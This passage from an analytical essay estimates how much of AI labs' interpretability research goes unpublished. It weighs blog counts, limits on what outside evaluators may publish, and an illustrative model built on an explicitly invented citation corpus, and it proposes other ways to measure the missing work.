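Counts of what labs do publish depend heavily on which sources are counted. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 items from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 from Google DeepMind's publications index, which goes back only to 2023. A language model judged from each title whether the item was about safety. The share of safety items fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. Finke acknowledges that a blog post and an entry in an index of papers are very different units.

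A reader of Finke's cross-posted version pointed out that the count had missed the *Alignment Science Blog*, a separate site that is the only place many of Anthropic's safety posts appear. Finke agreed that the analysis needed a second version. By May 2026, Anthropic listed 35 interpretability posts on its research page, and 231 posts across seven of its research areas. That total is far above 86, even allowing for five more months of posts and for posts listed under more than one area. The apparent fall in safety research at Anthropic may be partly due to where the company publishes its posts.

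Another commenter argued that public data couldn't answer Finke's question, because labs publish little of their research on frontier language models. Finke had expected successful results to come out after perhaps six months. The commenter replied that labs rarely share work that improves frontier models' abilities, though many are still good about publishing commercially useful safety research. If that is right, interpretability is probably better represented in public data than most lab research, at least until a finding also improves models' abilities. But Finke reports that safety researchers at Google DeepMind seem to have had more trouble getting permission to publish. His report is secondhand, but it is directly about safety research, unlike the newspaper accounts.

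A Chinese news report from August 2026, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"; 许, 2026), described a preprint by John Ioannidis of Stanford and his colleagues. They searched for papers from 317 AI companies that had been worth over $1 billion while privately owned, and kept only papers with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. More than half of the companies had none. OpenAI received almost 40% of all citations in the dataset, but only 8 of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers. These findings are weak evidence about interpretability, since most employees aren't researchers and the study didn't track blog posts or technical reports.

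Statements from the labs and their staff suggest that secrecy only partly explains why some work goes unpublished. OpenAI launched a blog for alignment research in December 2025, and the first post, *Hello World*, gave its aim as sharing "work that otherwise wouldn't have been published". Naomi Bashkansky, in *Announcing*, wrote that when she joined OpenAI's alignment team that January, she found more safety research than she expected. Much of it was too short or informal for the company's main blog, and most OpenAI researchers weren't on LessWrong. Commenting on her post, a Google DeepMind researcher said that the lab's staff mostly posted informal work, including interpretability updates, directly on the forums.

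The reason for not publishing affects which results go missing. A lab that guards its secrets will hold back findings about its newest models, while busy researchers will not write up small or negative results. A new blog also changes the counts, so OpenAI's published output would rise after December 2025 even if its researchers did the same amount of work.

More recent reporting concerns outside evaluators, whom labs let test their models. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, cites two people who knew about the labs' talks with evaluators. They said that until at least October 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had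 worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

Evaluators aren't necessarily interpretability researchers, but similar terms could apply to outsiders who study the internals of a lab's models. Strauss and colleagues write that universities working with AI companies usually need the company's approval to publish. The labs and evaluators also discussed banning reviewers from working at two labs at once, which would protect secrets but also close one way that methods pass between labs without being published.

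### Whether AI agents widen the gap

Labs now use AI systems for part of their research. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, relaying Axios, describes the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic as far more capable than their public ones. It also mentions an unreleased Claude that reportedly helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model that helped generate proofs for hundreds of problems.

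Agents could plausibly widen the gap. They could run far more experiments than staff have time to write up, and an agent can use a method from an outside paper without citing it. But agents can also draft papers and look up earlier work, which would make publishing easier and might improve the citations. The mathematical results, at least, did reach people outside the labs.

There seems to be no evidence on whether AI agents have changed the share of interpretability research that labs publish. A lab could provide it fairly easily by reporting how many of its internal interpretability write-ups each quarter came mainly from agents, how many did not, and how many of each kind it released.

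### How far the missing work could move a result

In the invented corpus used earlier for citation flows, 55% of the references in labs' published papers go to outside work. Let u be the share of lab work that is unpublished, and q the share of what that unpublished work draws on that comes from outside. The true figure for all lab work is then:

(1 − u) × 55% + u × q

Unpublished work may have no reference list, so q describes the references its authors would have made if they had written it up properly. Suppose q could be anything from 20% to 80%.

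| Lab work that is unpublished | True figure if q is 20% | True figure if q is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% | 67.5% |
| 80% | 27% | 75% |

The width of the range is u times the width of the guess about q, so it is 30 percentage points in the first row and 48 in the second. With no information about q, the second row would run from 11% to 91%.

There is no good reason to take the middle of the range for q. Unpublished work might draw less on outsiders, because it relies on internal tools and other unpublished results. It might also draw more on them, because running a well-known outside method on a new model is useful to the lab but too ordinary to publish. If half the work is unpublished, the claim that labs get most of their ideas from outside is false when q is below 45%. If 80% is unpublished, it is false when q is below about 49%. Values that low are plausible, so a published share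 of 55% is weak support for the claim.

Unpublished work also changes the expected share, because lab staff can build on internal papers that outsiders never see. The corpus has 100 published lab papers and 900 outside ones, so the expected share of lab references to outside work is 90%. If those 100 papers are half of what labs wrote, their staff could draw on 200 lab papers, and the expected share falls to 900/1,100, or 82%. That is above the top of the range, 67.5%, so labs would still favour their own work. If the 100 are a fifth, the expected share falls to 900/1,400, or 64%, while the top of the range rises to 75%, so labs might favour outside work.

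This last result assumes that the labs share all their unpublished work with one another. If the 400 unpublished papers instead came equally from three labs that kept them from one another, each lab could draw on about 1,133 papers and the expected share would be 79%, just above the top of the range.

The adjustment for influence on outsiders is probably smaller, but its size can't be settled either. In the same corpus, 6 of an outside paper's 20 references go to lab work. If each paper also took one uncited idea from a conversation with someone at a lab, the labs' share would rise from 30% to 33% (7 of 21). But outsiders talk to one another too, and one more uncited idea from another university would lower it to 32% (7 of 22). Counting each idea the same as a reference understates the influence of a conversation that changed the whole project.

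### Other traces

A researcher could start by listing the interpretability methods in each lab's system cards and finding the earliest public description of each method. This would catch outside methods that a lab uses on its products but never cites in a paper. However, a lab that writes short cards would appear to use fewer outside methods than a lab that writes long ones, even if it used just as many. A listed method also may not have mattered much, since Anthropic wrote only that it had "experimented" with the three methods it listed for Opus 4.6.

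Code can show use more directly, because a program usually comes with a list of the software it depends on. If a lab releases code that requires SAELens, an open-source library for sparse autoencoders, somebody at the lab has used an outside tool. Outside projects that depend on a lab's circuit-tracing code are evidence of influence in the other direction. But a lab may choose a popular outside library for the code it releases because outsiders already know it, and use something else internally. An engineer who copies fifty lines, or rewrites a method from scratch, leaves no dependency. Counting dependencies also credits whoever packaged a method, who may not have invented it.

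Hiring records can show when knowledge entered a lab. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between companies and universities, but they note that experts constantly move between the two. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a 2025 model, built on data from nearly seven million papers, in which the most cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The two groups differ in both career length and citations, so the comparison can't show which matters more. If labs recruit this way in interpretability, they will hire many of the outsiders whose work was most influential. But a lab that has already decided to work on a subject will also hire people who know it, so it matters whether the lab's work on the subject began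 before or after they arrived.

Grants also leave a record of links between labs and outside researchers. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute, and said that labs are better placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing. Grants could steer outsiders towards particular questions. But the money goes through the fund, so OpenAI may have no say over individual projects, and a researcher who thanks The Alignment Project may not mention OpenAI.

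Interviews with lab staff would come closest to measuring the missing quantity, q. An interviewer could ask each person to list the methods they used in their last five internal projects and say where they first came across each one. The answers would give an estimate without revealing any results. People forget where ideas came from, though, and may credit their own team too readily. Those who agree to talk may also be the ones with the most outside contacts, and the lab may want to approve what they say. Interviewing people who have recently left would avoid some of these problems, but their confidentiality agreements might not allow it.

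Even a rough estimate of q would help a good deal. If interviews showed that q was between 40% and 60%, the true figure would lie between 43% and 59%, whether labs left half or 80% of their work unpublished. If we knew instead that exactly half was unpublished, but q could still be anywhere from 20% to 80%, the range would be almost twice as wide.
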